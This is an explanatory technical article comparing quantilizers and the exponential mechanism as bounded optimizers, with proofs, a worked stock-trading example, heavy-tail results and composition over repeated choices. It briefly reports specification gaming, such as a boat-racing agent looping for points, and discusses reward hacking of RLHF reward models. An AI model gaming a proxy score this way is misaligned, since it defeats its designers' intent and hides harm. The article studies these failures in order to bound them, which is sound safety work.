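# The exponential mechanism and quantilizers as bounded optimizers over repeated choices

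## Two ways to choose a good option without choosing the best

The exponential mechanism and the quantilizer are rules for choosing at random among scored options. Both favour options with high scores, but only to a limited degree. The exponential mechanism comes from differential privacy, a branch of computer science concerned with publishing results from personal data without exposing any one person. The quantilizer comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers want. There seems to be no direct comparison of the two in either literature, so the side-by-side figures below come from the definitions and arithmetic on an invented example.

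### Why the top score can mislead

The obvious alternative to both rules is a maximizer, which always takes the option with the highest score. That works well when the score captures everything that matters, but the score is usually a proxy for something harder to measure. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects cases where the proxy failed. A program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners ran up points by driving in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that researchers evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over. Among ordinary ways of racing or walking, a higher score probably did mean a better performance, but this no longer held for the extreme scores that a maximizer selects.

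Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had the same worry about much more capable systems. Her example, which appears in MIRI's *New paper*, is an agent that has the task of winning money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash along the way. Suppose a fund builds such an agent, and each morning it must take one of five actions:

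| Action | Base probability (γ) | Proxy score (u) | Hidden cost (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep cash | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Buy hand-picked shares | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Borrow money to buy shares | 0.10 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Rig the market | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

The first column of numbers is the base distribution γ, a distribution over actions that the designers trust. Here it records how often human traders in the same job take each action. The proxy score u is the measurable quantity that ranks the actions, in this case expected profit on a scale from 0 to 1. The hidden cost c, in the last column, is harm that the proxy score leaves out. The designers know only that c is never negative. If they knew its value for each action, they could subtract it from the score and maximize the result.

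A human trader drawn from this base distribution earns an average score of 0.31 and causes an average hidden cost of 0.10 × 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.2. A maximizer rigs the market every time, for a score of 1 and a hidden cost of 100. One human trader in a hundred rigs the market too, so calling the base distribution "trusted" means only that the designers trust its average harm to be tolerable.

### The quantilizer

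Taylor introduced the quantilizer in 2015 and presented it in *Quantilizers*, a paper for the AAAI-16 workshop on AI, ethics and society. A quantilizer ranks all actions by proxy score, keeps the highest-ranked actions that together hold a fraction q of the base distribution's probability, and draws one of them in proportion to its base probability. With q = 0.2, the agent acts like a human trader on the most profitable fifth of that trader's mornings.

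To write this exactly, let M be the threshold score: the lowest score for which the actions above it have a total base probability of at most q. The quantilizer then gives action a the probability

- γ(a)/q, if u(a) is above M;
- (γ(a)/q) × (q − G)/T, if u(a) equals M, where G is the total base probability above the threshold and T the total base probability exactly at it;
- 0, if u(a) is below M.

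In the example, rigging the market and borrowing have a combined base probability of 0.11, which is less than 0.2. Adding the two actions that score 0.5 would bring the total to 0.56, which is more than 0.2, so M is 0.5. The probability of choosing rigging is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, and the probability of choosing borrowing is 0.10/0.2 = 0.50. That leaves a probability of 0.45 for the index fund and the hand-picked shares, which tie at the threshold.

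Definitions differ on how to handle this tie. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) splits the remainder in proportion to base probability, as in the formula above. This gives the index fund 0.30 and the hand-picked shares 0.15, which equal their base probabilities only by coincidence. Carey, citing Taylor, allows the tied actions to stand in any order. If the hand-picked shares come first, they get the whole 0.45, three times their base probability, and the index fund gets nothing. Under either rule, no action's probability can exceed 1/q times its base probability, so the safety argument still holds. The proportional rule has the advantage of giving one definite answer.

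At q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the base distribution unchanged. As q shrinks, it approaches the maximizer, and in the example it matches the maximizer at q = 0.01, when the top fraction contains only rigging.

MIRI presents quantilization as a way to make precise the idea of "satisficing", which means settling for any action whose score clears some minimum. A known weakness of satisficing is that one effective way to clear a minimum is to build a maximizer and hand the job over to it, and nothing in the definition of a satisficer counts against doing so. A quantilizer is less exposed to this because human traders almost never hand their job to such a machine, so that action starts with a tiny base probability. But this protection depends on the base distribution γ. If γ gives substantial weight to a harmful action with a high score, quantilizing will raise that weight.

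### The exponential mechanism

The exponential mechanism comes from research on differential privacy. Early work in that field, such as *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, protected people by adding random noise to a numerical answer before releasing it. This suits averages and counts, where a slightly wrong answer is nearly as useful as the true one. It fails for some decisions, such as setting a single price from many buyers' bids, where a slightly higher price may sell nothing at all. *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, by McSherry and Talwar (2007), introduced the exponential mechanism to deal with this auction problem. The mechanism chooses a price at random, with better prices more likely, instead of adding noise to the price itself.

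Differential privacy is a condition on a randomized algorithm. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) defines an algorithm as ε-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets that differ in one person's record and every set of possible outputs, the probability that the output falls in that set on one dataset is at most e^ε times the probability on the other. A weaker version adds a probability δ to this bound. The book's simplest example is a survey about illegal behaviour. Each respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, they flip again and say "yes" or "no" according to the second coin. Someone who has broken the law says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who has not says it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so the survey is ε-differentially private with ε = ln 3, about 1.1. A single "yes" proves little about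 the person who gave it, but the survey still gives a good estimate of how common the behaviour is.

The condition leads almost directly to an exponential rule. Ted's blog post *Choosing things privately with the exponential mechanism* shows this with a poll for the best book of the year. The leading book has 50 votes, two others have 49, one has 47 and two have 46. Suppose one extra voter may change any book's chance of winning by at most a factor of 2. A book one vote behind would draw level with the leader if one more person voted for it, so it must already have at least half the leader's chance. A book three votes behind would need three more votes, so it must have at least an eighth. If each book gets the smallest chance this argument allows, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. If these were the only books, the leader would win with probability 1/2.25, or about 44%.

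For a general score the rule is to choose option a with probability

γ(a) × exp(βu(a)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of γ(b) × exp(βu(b)) over all options b, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The strength β sets how sharply the mechanism favours high scores. In privacy work its value follows from the guarantee that the designer wants. Dwork and Roth use β = ε/(2Δ), where Δ is the most that one person's data can change any score. The 2 is there because a change in the data can alter both the weight of an option and the total Z.

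The original 2007 definition multiplies the exponential weight by a base measure, γ(a), which weights the options independently of the data. The textbook version in Dwork and Roth omits this factor, which amounts to giving all options equal base weight. So does the "Boltzmann" choice rule that Turner and Tadepalli consider alongside quantilizers. Machine learning researchers often call this rule softmax selection. With the base measure included, the exponential mechanism and the quantilizer both take a base distribution and a score as inputs.

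Setting β = ln 16 (about 2.77) for the trading agent gives round numbers. The exponential weights of the five actions are then 1, 4, 4, 8 and 16, and Z is 0.44 + 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.16 = 3.2. Each action's new probability is its base probability times its weight, divided by 3.2.

| Action | Base | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | Exponential mechanism, β = ln 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep cash | 0.44 | 0 | 0.1375 |
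| Buy an index fund | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Buy hand-picked shares | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1875 |
| Borrow money to buy shares | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Rig the market | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| *Average proxy score* | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| *Average hidden cost* | 1.2 | 6.0 | 5.5 |

The two rules make rigging equally likely but differ in nearly every other way. The quantilizer reduces the probability of keeping cash to zero and gives borrowing and rigging the same full boost, although their scores differ. The exponential mechanism leaves every option possible and boosts rigging twice as much as borrowing because rigging scores higher. At β = 0 it returns the base distribution, and as β grows it too turns into a maximizer. At β = 9.2, it rigs the market 41% of the time.

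### Measuring the distance from the base

Three quantities describe how far a mechanism has moved from its base distribution. All three are based on the ratio of an action's probability under the mechanism to its base probability.

The log-ratio is the natural logarithm of that ratio for a single action. For borrowing, it is ln(0.50/0.10) = 1.61 under the quantilizer and ln(0.25/0.10) = 0.92 under the exponential mechanism. A negative value means the mechanism makes the action less likely. Keeping cash has a log-ratio of −1.16 under the exponential mechanism and minus infinity under the quantilizer, which never chooses it. Dwork and Roth call the same quantity privacy loss when the two probabilities come from two neighbouring datasets. Under the exponential mechanism, the log-ratio is βu(a) − ln Z, which is linear in the score. In the example, it ranges from −1.16 to 1.61, a difference of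 exactly β.

The worst-case ratio is the largest factor by which a rule raises the probability of any action. It is 5 for both rules here, since both raise the probability of rigging from 0.01 to 0.05, and the quantilizer also makes borrowing five times as likely. The ratio matters because it limits harm that nobody has described. If no action becomes more than five times as likely, then no hidden cost can become more than five times as large on average, whichever actions carry it. Taylor's cost bound for quantilizers, with 1/q as the factor, rests on this reasoning. Dwork and Roth use the same reasoning to show that ε-differential privacy keeps any person's expected utility within a factor of e^ε of what it would have been without their data, whatever that person cares about. In the example, the quantilizer reaches the limit, with a hidden cost of 6.0 against 1.2, because only the two actions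 it makes five times as likely cause harm. The exponential mechanism's hidden cost is slightly lower, at 5.5.

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over actions drawn from the mechanism. For the quantilizer, 55% of draws have a log-ratio of 1.61 and the other 45% have a log-ratio of 0, so the average is 0.89. For the exponential mechanism, the average is 0.1375 × (−1.16) + 0.5625 × 0.22 + 0.25 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 1.61, or about 0.28. The divergence of the base from the quantilizer, which averages the reversed log-ratio over actions drawn from the base, is infinite because human traders often keep cash and the quantilizer never does.

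With the same worst-case ratio, the exponential mechanism moves about a third as far from the base on average as the quantilizer does. It also earns less, 0.52 compared with 0.65, so one morning's figures don't show that it is the better rule.

But the fund trades every morning. If the agent quantilizes each day separately, a pair of actions on two successive days can become 5 × 5 = 25 times as likely as under the base distribution, and some harms depend on what the agent does over many days. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Privacy researchers face a similar problem when an analyst asks many questions of the same data, and they have theorems that bound the total privacy loss. Both rules limit each individual choice, which leaves open how far a long run of choices can depart from what the base distribution would have produced.

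## What is proved about a single choice

For a single choice, the guarantees of both rules have short proofs. The quantilizer also gives the highest possible average score for a given limit on the worst-case ratio to the base distribution, and the exponential mechanism does so for a given limit on the KL divergence from it. Which limit matters more depends on how large the hidden harm can get.

### The quantilizer's bound

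Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer gives to action a. Only an action exactly at the threshold score needs an argument, because Q(a) is γ(a)/q above the threshold and 0 below it. At the threshold, γ(a)/q is multiplied by (q − G)/T, where G and T are the base probabilities above and at the threshold. By the choice of threshold, the actions at or above it hold at least q between them. This means G + T ≥ q, so the fraction (q − G)/T is at most 1, and for every action

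Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Carey proves the same inequality for quantilizers that put tied actions in an arbitrary order.

Now take any hidden cost c that is never negative, multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the right side is 1/q times the base distribution's. As MIRI puts it, a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% therefore causes at most 10 times the base's expected hidden cost, and one that samples from the top 1% causes at most 100 times. The proof assumes only that c is nonnegative.

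### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved a converse, which Carey restates with a proof. Suppose a rule raises the probability of some action a by a factor of more than 1/q, and let the hidden cost be 1/γ(a) for that action and 0 for all others. The expected hidden cost is then 1 under the base and more than 1/q under the rule, because it equals the factor by which the rule raised the action's probability. So a rule meets the cost bound for every hidden cost only if it raises no action's probability by a factor of more than 1/q. In the trading example, if rigging the market has a hidden cost of 100 and every other action has none, human traders have an expected cost of 1, and both rules with a worst-case ratio of 5 have an expected cost of 5.

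A rule that sometimes takes an action with a base probability of zero has no guarantee, because the base's expected cost does not depend on that action's cost. Carey points out that this affects a common way of combining imitation with optimization, which is to pick the single action with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to human behaviour. When actions form a continuum, each action has a base probability of zero, so the hidden cost of the chosen one can be arbitrarily large. The quantilizer avoids this by choosing at random.

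The optimality result follows from the cap on probabilities. Suppose a rule gives each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q, but gives some probability to a low-scoring action while a higher-scoring one is still below its cap. Moving some of that probability to the higher-scoring action, up to its cap, raises the average score. When no such move remains, the highest-scoring actions are all at their caps and the rule is a quantilizer. With a cap of five times the base probability, the trading agent can rig the market at most 5% of the time and borrow at most 50% of the time. It can score at most 0.5 on each of the remaining 45% of choices, so no rule under this cap can average more than 0.65.

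These results leave the choice of q to the designers. If they can estimate the base's expected hidden cost, k, in the same units as the score, then the quantilizer's expected score after hidden cost is at least its average score minus k/q. For the trading agent k is 1.2, so a quantilizer with q = 0.2 guarantees only 0.65 − 6 = −5.35. Copying the human traders guarantees 0.31 − 1.2 = −0.89, and any q below 1 gives a lower guarantee. Quantilizing improves the guarantee only when the base's expected hidden cost is small compared with the possible gain in score.

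### What the score is allowed to miss

Carey considers a score that can miss benefits as well as harms. The designers still know that the hidden effects, averaged over the base distribution, are no worse than a loss of k. The best guarantee then depends on how large the missed benefits and harms can be.

| What the score can miss | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
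| Harm of any size, no benefit | Quantilizer | Its average score − k/q |
| Harm of any size, benefit up to b | Quantilizer | Its average score − k/q − b(1 − q)/q |
| Harm up to L, benefit of any size | Maximizer or the base itself, whichever guarantees more | Top score − L, or the base's average score − k |
| Harm and benefit of any size | The base itself | The base's average score − k |

Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because they can offset harm in the base's average. If human traders sometimes do good that the score misses, an average hidden loss of 1.2 could include larger losses. With q = 0.2, each unit of b, the largest possible hidden benefit, weakens the guarantee by another 4 units. The proof subtracts b from every hidden effect so that none is positive, applies the 1/q bound and then adds b back.

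If the benefits have no upper limit, they can all come from an action that the quantilizer never takes, such as keeping cash. Every action in the top fraction could then do the maximum harm L without making the base bad on average. In that case, a quantilizer is no safer than a maximizer and earns a lower score.

When both harms and benefits are unlimited, any rule that differs from the base loses the guarantee. Such a rule must take some action more often than the base does and another less often. Suppose the first action causes a harm and the second brings a benefit, sized so that they cancel under the base. As both are scaled up, the base's average stays at zero while the rule's expected loss grows without limit. This applies to both the exponential mechanism and the quantilizer.

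MIRI reports a related limit from Taylor's paper. Quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility. If human decisions cause large harms and large benefits that roughly cancel out, a quantilizer can keep much of the harm and lose the benefits. Like Taylor's original result, the bounds below all assume that the hidden cost is never negative.

### Bounds for the exponential mechanism

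Scores run from 0 to 1, so the log-ratio βu(a) − ln Z lies between −ln Z and β − ln Z, an interval of length β. Z is the base's average of exp(βu), so it lies between 1 and exp(β). The ratio is therefore at most exp(β), and by the same argument as for the quantilizer, the expected hidden cost is at most exp(β) times the base's.

This bound is often much higher than the true ratio. The exponential function is convex, so Z is at least exp(βm), where m is the base's average score, and the worst-case ratio is at most exp(β(1 − m)). For the trading agent with β = ln 16, the general bound is 16, the sharper bound is 6.8 and the true ratio is 5. The ratio approaches exp(β) only when almost all of the base probability is on actions that score close to 0. If one action in a million scores 1 and the rest score 0, then β = 8 gives a ratio of 2,972, compared with a bound of 2,981.

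A bound on the KL divergence comes from privacy research. Rogers and Steinke (2021), in *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism*, set out the proof for two similar datasets. It needs only the fact that the log-ratio lies in an interval of some length η, so it also works for a comparison with the base, where η = β. The main tool is Hoeffding's lemma, which concerns any random quantity X that stays within an interval of length η. For every number λ, the lemma gives

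average of exp(λX) ≤ exp(λ × average of X + λ²η²/8).

Let X be the log-ratio of an action drawn from the mechanism, and set λ = −1. Then exp(−X) is the action's base probability divided by its probability under the mechanism. The average of exp(−X) over the mechanism's choices is the sum of all the base probabilities, which is 1. The average of X is the KL divergence, so the lemma becomes 1 ≤ exp(−KL + β²/8), which means the KL divergence is at most β²/8.

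For the trading agent, this bound is 0.96, while the true value is 0.28. The bound is nearly exact when β is small and the base divides its probability evenly between actions that score 0 and actions that score 1. A quantilizer's KL divergence is at most ln(1/q), and it equals ln(1/q) when the quantilizer multiplies the base probability of every action it takes by 1/q.

The exponential mechanism also has an optimality result of its own. It rests on an inequality that appears in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026). For any rule R and any function F of the actions,

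R's average of F ≤ KL(R‖γ) + ln(the base's average of exp(F)),

where KL(R‖γ) is the KL divergence of R from the base. Setting F = βu and dividing by β shows that R's average score is at most (KL(R‖γ) + ln Z)/β. The exponential mechanism reaches this limit exactly, because its KL divergence is the average of βu − ln Z. Any rule with the same KL divergence or a smaller one must therefore have an average score no higher than the exponential mechanism's.

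The same result is familiar from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score well on a learned model of human preferences. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, state that the policy that earns the most reward within a limit on KL divergence from the original model is that model's distribution, reweighted by an exponential of the reward.

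### A comparison with evenly spread scores

Suppose every score from 0 to 1 is equally likely under the base distribution. The results below follow directly from the two definitions. With q = 1/8, the quantilizer draws a score uniformly from 0.875 to 1. The exponential mechanism draws a score u with density β exp(βu)/(exp(β) − 1), which is highest at u = 1. Its average score is 1/(1 − exp(−β)) − 1/β.

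| Rule | Average score | Worst-case ratio | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/8 | 0.9375 | 8 | 2.08 |
| Exponential mechanism, β ≈ 8 | 0.875 | 8 | 1.08 |
| Exponential mechanism, β ≈ 21.7 | 0.954 | 21.7 | 2.08 |

At a worst-case ratio of 8, the quantilizer scores 0.0625 higher than the exponential mechanism. At a KL divergence of ln 8, about 2.08, the exponential mechanism scores slightly higher, but it picks an action from the top 1% of scores 19.5% of the time, while the quantilizer does so 8% of the time. If the harmful actions are all in that top 1%, the exponential mechanism causes more than twice as much hidden harm as the quantilizer.

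A quantilizer can guarantee a higher score minus hidden cost than the exponential mechanism can. If the base's expected hidden cost is k = 1/128, a quantilizer guarantees 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest at q = √(2k) = 1/8, where it equals 0.875. The exponential mechanism's best guarantee is about 0.823, at β ≈ 11.3. Copying the base guarantees 0.492.

Designers also know the quantilizer's worst-case ratio before they see any scores. The exponential mechanism's ratio depends on how the scores are spread, so β = 8 could give a ratio of 8 or nearly 3,000. To guarantee a ratio of at most 8 for every score function, designers would have to set β = ln 8. With evenly spread scores, the average score at that setting is only 0.66.

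Widening the gap between two scores also changes the exponential mechanism's probabilities, whereas the quantilizer depends only on the scores' order. If the expected profits are accurate, the exponential mechanism uses information that the quantilizer ignores, but if only their ranking is reliable, the quantilizer is less exposed to the errors.

### Why a KL limit alone does not cap hidden cost

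Suppose that one action in a million under the base distribution has a hidden cost of 1,000,000 and all the others have none. The base's expected hidden cost is 1. Consider a rule that takes the harmful action 1% of the time and otherwise keeps the base's proportions. Its expected hidden cost is 10,000, but its KL divergence is only

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.08.

That is less than a tenth of the trading quantilizer's KL divergence of 0.89, yet the trading quantilizer can multiply the hidden cost by at most 5. The KL divergence stays small because it is an average in which the harmful action's large log-ratio has a weight of only 1%. The rule is itself an exponential mechanism with β = 9.2 and a score of 1 for the harmful action and 0 for everything else. If the harmful action instead has a probability of one in a trillion and a cost of a trillion, a rule with the same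 KL divergence can multiply the hidden cost by about 3.9 billion.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for any such distribution, there is another with an average as high as you like and a KL divergence from the original as small as you like.

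The construction raises the total probability of values above some high value t to c/t, where c is a constant. These values then add at least c to the average, because each is larger than t. The KL divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which they became more likely. In a heavy-tailed distribution, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. But in a light-tailed distribution, a limited KL divergence allows only a limited change in the average, and that change shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does.

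The theorem is about reward in RLHF, but it applies to any numerical quantity, including hidden cost. A KL limit protects against hidden cost only if extreme costs are rare enough under the base. Designers who know only that the cost is never negative cannot assume this. The quantilizer's bound needs only a finite average cost under the base.

It is less clear how often the failure would occur in practice. The proof shows that bad policies exist within a KL limit, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also used two reward models, the systems that assign scores in RLHF, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens each. The larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, also scored 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

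They then searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This is good evidence that the score was hard to exploit in this way, but much weaker evidence about harms the score does not measure, whose distribution could have a quite different tail.

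One remedy they discuss is to bound the reward. With scores between 0 and 1, an exponential mechanism with a fixed β has a finite worst-case ratio, exp(β). But a designer who fixes the KL divergence and adjusts β to match loses this protection, as the one-in-a-million example shows. Bounding can also damage the score. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which has no incentive to take account of very large gains or losses if its rewards are clipped.

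Heavy-tailed error can also limit what a quantilizer achieves. Another of their theorems covers a system that picks at random among all outcomes with a reward above some threshold, which is how a quantilizer behaves when no tie falls at its threshold. Suppose the reward is the sum of true value and an independent error, and the error has a much heavier tail than the true value. As the threshold rises, the average true value falls back to the base's average, because the highest rewards are nearly all due to error. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead rises without limit. The 1/q bound still holds in the heavy-tailed case, but lowering q eventually adds risk without any benefit.

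Later work has added conditions under which a KL limit is enough. If the scoring error always stays within an interval of width M, a KL divergence of d can change the average error by at most M√(d/2), according to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). The bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, which uses KL divergence to limit how much two distributions can differ in the probability of any event. For the trading agent, whose hidden cost runs from 0 to 100, the exponential mechanism's KL divergence of 0.28 means the average hidden cost can rise by at most about 37. The actual rise is 4.3, and the worst-case ratio of 5 already limits it to 4.8. For the one-in-a-million action, M is a million, so the bound is too loose to be much use.

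The heavy-tailed case remains difficult for methods that rely on KL divergence. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for learning with a KL penalty when the learner's model of the reward is somewhat wrong, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves the heavy-tailed case to future work.

### Limits between KL divergence and the worst-case ratio

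Zhang and colleagues respond to the problem by replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order α. For α above 1, the Rényi divergence of a rule P from the base is

(1/(α − 1)) × ln Σ P(a)^α γ(a)^(1 − α).

Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the worst-case probability ratio as α grows without limit. A higher order gives more weight to the actions whose probability has risen most. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any α above 1, a fixed limit on Rényi divergence limits the average reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

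That class requires the probability of a reward above x to fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ. It excludes power-law tails, such as those of the Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which Kwa and colleagues use to illustrate the failure of KL limits.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* also contains a bound that covers that case, based on chi-squared divergence, which corresponds to α = 2. It limits the expected cost if the average *squared* cost under the base is finite. In the one-in-a-million example, the square root of the average squared cost is 1,000, and the bound comes to about 10,050, close to the true expected cost of 10,000. So a limit of order 2 works, but designers have to know something about the average squared cost. Higher orders need weaker assumptions about extreme costs, but only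 a limit on the worst-case ratio works with the average cost alone.

Zhang and colleagues also find the rule that earns the most reward within a Rényi limit. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow pure maximization, the rule gives action a a probability proportional to

γ(a) × max(u(a) − t, 0)^(1/(α − 1)),

where the limit determines the threshold t. Both rules from the previous section turn out to be limits of this formula, although Zhang and colleagues do not draw the connection to quantilizers. As α grows, the exponent 1/(α − 1) goes to zero. Every action above the threshold then gets a multiplier of 1 and every action below it gets 0, which is a quantilizer. As α falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit. If t moves down at the same time as −1/(β(α − 1)), the multiplier is proportional to (1 + β(α − 1)u(a))^(1/(α − 1)), which approaches exp(βu(a)), the weight in the exponential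 mechanism.

The rule for α = 2 falls in between, and its multiplier rises linearly above the threshold. For evenly spread scores and a worst-case ratio of 8, its average score is 0.917, compared with 0.9375 for the quantilizer and 0.875 for the exponential mechanism.

Best-of-n sampling, which draws n actions from the base and takes the one with the highest score, also has a bounded worst-case ratio. An action can be chosen only if it is drawn, which happens with probability at most nγ(a), so the ratio is at most n. Best-of-8 therefore has the same bound on hidden cost as a quantilizer with q = 1/8. When scores are evenly spread, best-of-8 averages 0.889. Zhang and colleagues find that, for their class of heavy-tailed rewards, best-of-n sampling avoids the severe failures that a KL limit permits.

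### The quantilizer as a limit of the exponential mechanism

There is also a more direct way to get from one rule to the other. Replace the score with a pass mark: s(a) = 1 if action a is in the top fraction q, and 0 if it is not. The exponential mechanism on this new score multiplies the base probability of every passing action by

exp(β)/(q exp(β) + 1 − q),

and that of every other action by 1/(q exp(β) + 1 − q). As β grows, the first multiplier approaches 1/q and the second approaches 0. These are the quantilizer's multipliers, so the quantilizer is the limit of the exponential mechanism on the pass mark.

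Ties at the threshold need an extra step. In the trading example with q = 0.2, the index fund and the hand-picked shares tie, and only a fifth of their combined base probability fits into the top fraction. If each passes at random with probability 0.2, the total probability of passing is exactly q and the limit gives the right answer.

The exponential mechanism can come close to the quantilizer without a large β. For evenly spread scores with q = 1/8 and β = 8, the mechanism applied to the pass mark picks an action outside the top eighth only 0.23% of the time. Its average score is 0.936 and its worst-case ratio is 7.98. Applied to the original score with the same β, it has almost the same ratio but an average of only 0.875. Most of the difference between the two rules therefore comes from using the full score instead of a pass mark.

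The general bound of exp(β) is useless here because it grows without limit, while the true ratio never exceeds 1/q. The interval containing the log-ratios has length β, so it also grows without limit. In the limit, the probabilities of the rejected actions no longer have a positive lower bound.

### Privacy compares two datasets

Differential privacy compares a mechanism's choices on two similar datasets, and the base distribution γ need not be the mechanism's output distribution on either. A privacy argument gives a bound against the base only if the second dataset gives every action a score of zero. The exponential mechanism then samples from γ, so its privacy loss between the two datasets is its log-ratio against the base.

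The two comparisons can give very different numbers, so a mechanism can protect each person's rating very well and still move far from what human traders do. Suppose each score in the trading example is the average of ratings between 0 and 1 from 1,000 analysts, so that one analyst can change a score by at most Δ = 0.001. With β = 8, the exponential mechanism is ε-differentially private with ε = 2βΔ = 0.016, so one changed rating can alter the probability of any action by at most about 1.6%. The general bound still allows an action to become 2,981 times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

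The usual privacy argument uses the largest change in any score. Switching the whole score off changes scores by up to 1, so the argument would place the log-ratio in an interval of length 2β. Rogers and Steinke give a slightly sharper version, noting that the proof still works with half the gap between the largest and smallest changes. Here all the changes are in the same direction and between 0 and 1, so half the gap is 1/2 and the interval has length β, as in the direct calculation.

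A quantilizer is not differentially private in general. With q = 0.2, the trading agent buys the index fund with probability 0.30 and hand-picked shares with probability 0.15, because the two tie with a score of 0.5. If a change in one analyst's rating raises the index fund's score to 0.501, the index fund's probability rises to 0.45 and that of hand-picked shares drops to zero. Anyone who sees the agent buy hand-picked shares therefore knows that the rating did not change. No finite ε allows a probability to go from 0.15 to zero, so the slack δ would have to be at least 0.15. Under the exponential mechanism with β = ln 16, the same change lowers the probability of buying hand-picked shares only from 0.1875 to 0.1873.

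The difference arises because one analyst can move an action's pass mark from 0 to 1, however small the change in the original score. The exponential mechanism on the pass mark is therefore differentially private with ε = 2β, and this guarantee weakens without limit as the mechanism approaches a true quantilizer. The same zero probabilities give the quantilizer's log-ratio an infinite range, so the composition theorems for bounded-range mechanisms do not apply to it.

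## Why the quantilizer's bound multiplies over a chain

If the trading agent quantilizes every morning with q = 0.2, each choice can make an action up to 5 times as likely as under the base distribution. These factors multiply, even when each choice depends on all the earlier ones, so a particular trading week of five actions can become up to 3,125 times as likely, and a run of 20 actions up to about 95 trillion times as likely.

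### Multiplying the single-choice bounds

The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first action, times the probability of the second action given the first, and so on. Let h be the history before a choice, meaning all the actions so far and everything that happened in response. Let γ(a|h) be the base probability of action a after that history and Q(a|h) the quantilizer's. The single-choice proof works after any history, so

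Q(a|h) ≤ γ(a|h)/q.

Multiplying these inequalities along a sequence of n actions gives

Q(a₁, …, aₙ) ≤ (1/q)^n × γ(a₁, …, aₙ).

The market's responses don't affect the bound because, after a given history, prices are as likely to fall for the quantilizer as for a human trader. These probabilities cancel when we compare how likely a sequence is under each. Summing over sequences, as we did over actions, shows that the quantilizer's expected hidden cost over the whole sequence is at most (1/q)^n times the base's, provided the cost is nonnegative. If q varies between choices, the factor is the product of the values of 1/q.

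The trading agent reaches this limit. It borrows on half of all mornings, while human traders borrow on a tenth. If each morning is independent, human traders borrow five days running in one week out of 100,000, and the agent does so in one week out of 32. If the only hidden harm is a debt that becomes unpayable after five straight days of borrowing, the agent causes that harm 3,125 times as often as human traders do.

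The derivation also assumes that the designers know the base probabilities after every history. A human trader would borrow ten days in a row once in ten billion fortnights, so the designers have no record of what a human does next. The agent does so about once in a thousand fortnights, and from then on its base distribution is an extrapolation.

### The same sum in differential privacy

Privacy researchers call their version of this result basic composition. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, motivates it with the example of an employer who sees how many staff are having treatment for cancer. The count alone identifies nobody, but if it rises on the day someone joins the company, the two facts together reveal that person's diagnosis.

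The theorem covers several independent algorithms that run on the same data, each differentially private with its own ε. Publishing all their outputs is differentially private with an ε equal to the sum. The proof writes the probability of a list of outputs as a product and bounds each factor by exp(ε), just as the quantilizer's proof bounds each factor by 1/q. So ln(1/q) corresponds to ε, and n choices have a log-ratio of at most n × ln(1/q). With q = 0.2, each choice adds 1.61 to this bound. Steinke also extends the sum to algorithms that use the outputs of earlier ones, as when an agent reacts to its own history.

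A quantilizer's ratio has no positive lower limit, as differential privacy would require, but the upper half of the proof doesn't need one.

Steinke shows that the sum is the best possible guarantee that holds for every output. The example is a mechanism that adds Laplace noise to each of k numbers and publishes the results. It is run on two datasets that differ by 1 in every number. Some lists of outputs reach the full ratio, but only when all k noise terms are positive, which happens with probability 2^(−k), or about one in 10^30 for k = 100.

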